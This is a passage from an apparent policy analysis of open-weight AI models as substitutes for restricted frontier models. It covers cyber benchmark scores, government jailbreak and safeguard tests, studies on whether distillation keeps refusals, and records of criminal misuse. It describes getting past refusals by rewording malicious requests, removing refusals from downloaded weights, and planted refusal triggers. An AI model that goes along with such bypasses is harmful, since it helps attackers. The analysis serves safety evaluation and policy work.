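|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
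| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2's scores ranged from 37% to 98% of Mythos Preview's, so the 60% in the earlier worked example is a reasonable middle value. But harm may not increase in proportion to scores. Using the open model instead of Mythos Preview makes almost no difference for answering science questions but a large difference for attacking browsers.

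*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3, an open model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3's total score was a third higher than GLM-5.2's. However, K3 was no substitute for the best closed models at the final and most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice. It never managed this, while they did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

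K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for an attacker to follow, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones.

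For all these comparisons, the institutes switched off the American models' filters to find out the most the models could do. But a criminal with an ordinary account gets those models with the filters on. For an attack that the filters block, a weaker open model may be more useful, even if it is seven months behind.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the research group SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind in both cybersecurity and biology. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the biology lag as detailed as those from AISI and CAISI for cyber, and the two lags may differ. The lag varies even between ordinary skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

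### Government tests of safeguards

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. NIST published the results with a statement from the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The department was therefore promoting American models, which is a reason to seek confirmation from independent tests.

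CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. It downloaded the open models and ran them as a private user would, but tested the public versions of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with filters on. In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

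GLM-5.2 was far more willing to do the work itself. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack over as many as 300 steps, and it refused none of them. The difference seems to come from how the requests are worded. Much cybersecurity work is the same for attackers and defenders, so a model trained to refuse openly criminal requests may do the same job for someone who doesn't mention a crime. Refusals of this kind mainly stop people careless enough to reveal a criminal purpose.

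In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The contrast with American models was starker in SaferAI's test, where GLM-5.2 refused no tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently.

Britain's AISI agrees with CAISI on cyber, reporting that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but did it when AISI asked again a few times. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment either. Two governments have now found the same weakness in models from three Chinese developers, and Britain has no obvious reason to favor American companies.

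These tests measured only what a user can get by prompting the model. CAISI left every model's built-in refusals in place, so it calls its results a lower bound on misuse. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, which AISI says is often easy, and people share copies already altered this way. The worked example assumed that an open model's safeguards stop 10% of misusers. The figure is probably close to zero for determined misusers, but it could be well above 10% for people who ask the standard version an openly harmful question on impulse.

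### Do refusals survive distillation?

When Anthropic disclosed the first campaigns in February 2026, it said that models built by illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but gave no measurements. Distillation does not carry over filters and account checks, because they are not part of the model. Its effect on refusals is harder to predict, since a student model might learn its teacher's refusals but might also lose ones it already had.

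In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, for about $12. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA 3 before the training.

The student model became less safe than both Meditron, its teacher, and the original LLaMA model. But Meditron gave unsafe answers two thirds of the time, which makes it a poor stand-in for Claude. The experiment also lacked a version of LLaMA trained on medical answers written by people, so the extra unsafe answers might come from distillation or from any further training on harmless text.

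*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison. The researchers took small safety-trained models from three families and trained them further on 15,000 harmless instructions. Some models learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while others also learned from the output probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with, using the test on which each family's distilled model lost the most safety.

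| Student model | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | With distillation | With distillation, no chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Distillation weakened refusals in all three models. Ordinary training on the reference answers weakened them just as much in Gemma and Qwen, so most of the loss in those two did not come from copying a teacher. Only LLaMA clearly lost more refusals with distillation than with ordinary training. The last column shows results from training without the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all their refusals in that format, so a fairly minor technical choice can determine whether a student stays safe.

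An outsider's lack of access to the teacher's probabilities may also limit how much of its refusal behavior a student inherits. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher models a hidden habit of refusing whenever a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while students trained on their probabilities could inherit much more. Because a planted trigger is rarer than an ordinary harmful request, the study may understate how well normal refusals carry over. The 2023 imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution from its text alone.

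DeepSeek's small models, which learned from R1's reasoning traces, show hints of the same thing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether one of them refused could depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. A second one, built on a different base model, showed the same pattern. Since the two had only R1 in common, they probably learned it from R1.

A developer can also distil caution on purpose, with uneven results. In *SafeSteer* (2026), student models became safer by learning from a teacher that refused nearly everything, without becoming reluctant to answer harmless questions. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one of the R1 students became 25.3% safer after training on another model's safety data, but reasoned worse. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three open models became less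 safe after researchers trained them on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in many languages.

Anthropic's claim is therefore fair for a copier who makes no effort on safety, but much less certain for a large laboratory, which does its own safety training after distilling. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. None of these experiments used a student close to the size of GLM or Kimi, and most used teachers far weaker than Claude.

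The claim also overstates how much distillation affects safeguards. Someone who downloads Amazon's Ergo can remove its refusals just as they could remove Kimi's, whether or not either model was distilled from Claude. But a distilled model kept behind an API could have its own filters and monitoring. If distillation makes the world less safe, it does so mainly by making open models more capable.

A teacher model's refusals may limit the cyberattack skills that a distilled model learns from it. The LessWrong essay on K3 and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* both suggest that distillation could explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This protection may not last, because a model can also gain these skills without a teacher. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills by having it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's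 new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Evidence that people switch

Open-weight models are popular. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* cites CAISI's finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

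Neither figure measures how many people restrictions drove away. DeepSeek's downloads would have soared even without restrictions, because it released R1 in January 2025. Fireworks is an American company, and most of its customers can buy Claude or GPT.

Price alone is enough to explain many downloads of Chinese open-weight models. In AISI's simulated network attack, 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) also presents the Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. To isolate the effect of losing access, researchers would have to compare downloads in newly blocked countries with downloads in similar countries that kept their access. Hosting sites and model libraries may have the records, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

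National model programmes are a little more informative, because governments explain their reasons. But Latam-GPT and Singapore's national programme, both among RUSI's examples, predate the June 2026 directive. Singapore's programme released a model built on Qwen in November 2025. The directive can't have started these projects, though it may have brought them more money or political support.

### Which models criminals use

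The best public record of which AI models criminals choose is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, fraud and surveillance. The people responsible used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation.

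This finding may mean that tighter safeguards on Fable and vetting for Mythos worked. But Anthropic can observe only what people do with Claude, so its records would look the same whether would-be attackers gave up or switched to running GLM-5.3 on their own machines. The finding therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how many switched to open models.

The report's Opus cases could include attackers who switched to Opus after Fable refused them, as Zhipu did when it wanted cyber training data. Fable was also available to the public for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, mostly near the end, so Anthropic would have had less misuse to find even without better safeguards.

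In these cases, capable criminals and a suspected Russian espionage group were still using Claude in 2026, when free models with no monitoring were available, which counts against rapid displacement. Some went to considerable trouble to get access. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI API keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They evidently thought a supervised model was worth the risk of discovery. These cases don't support much generalisation, because Anthropic's sample doesn't include the criminals who preferred open models.

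Older evidence from criminal markets is mixed, with sellers using both closed and open-weight models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals as WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok, a closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Open models have improved greatly since then. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies rated GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. These ratings are more favorable than CAISI's, and they concern what hackers could do with the model rather than what they have done.

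Police and security firms could fill this gap. When they recover an attacker's server, they can often tell which model its software calls. Counting how often each model appears before and after a restriction would provide much better evidence than any single developer's logs.

### How long the best open models will stay open

The supply of substitutes depends heavily on the Chinese government, because Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest ones. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). The Wire China suggested that limits might still become necessary.

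In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave selected security partners access first. This was the same idea as Project Glasswing, but with a much shorter head start and a public download at the end.

In October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Existing models such as GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. A new model isn't public before its first release, so releasing a very capable one might still require a licence.

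If Beijing used that power to hold back China's strongest models, it could do more to limit what misusers can download than any American access rule could. The best remaining open models would come from American developers such as Amazon, whose open model trails Moonshot's by about three months. However, controls would not affect weights already in circulation.
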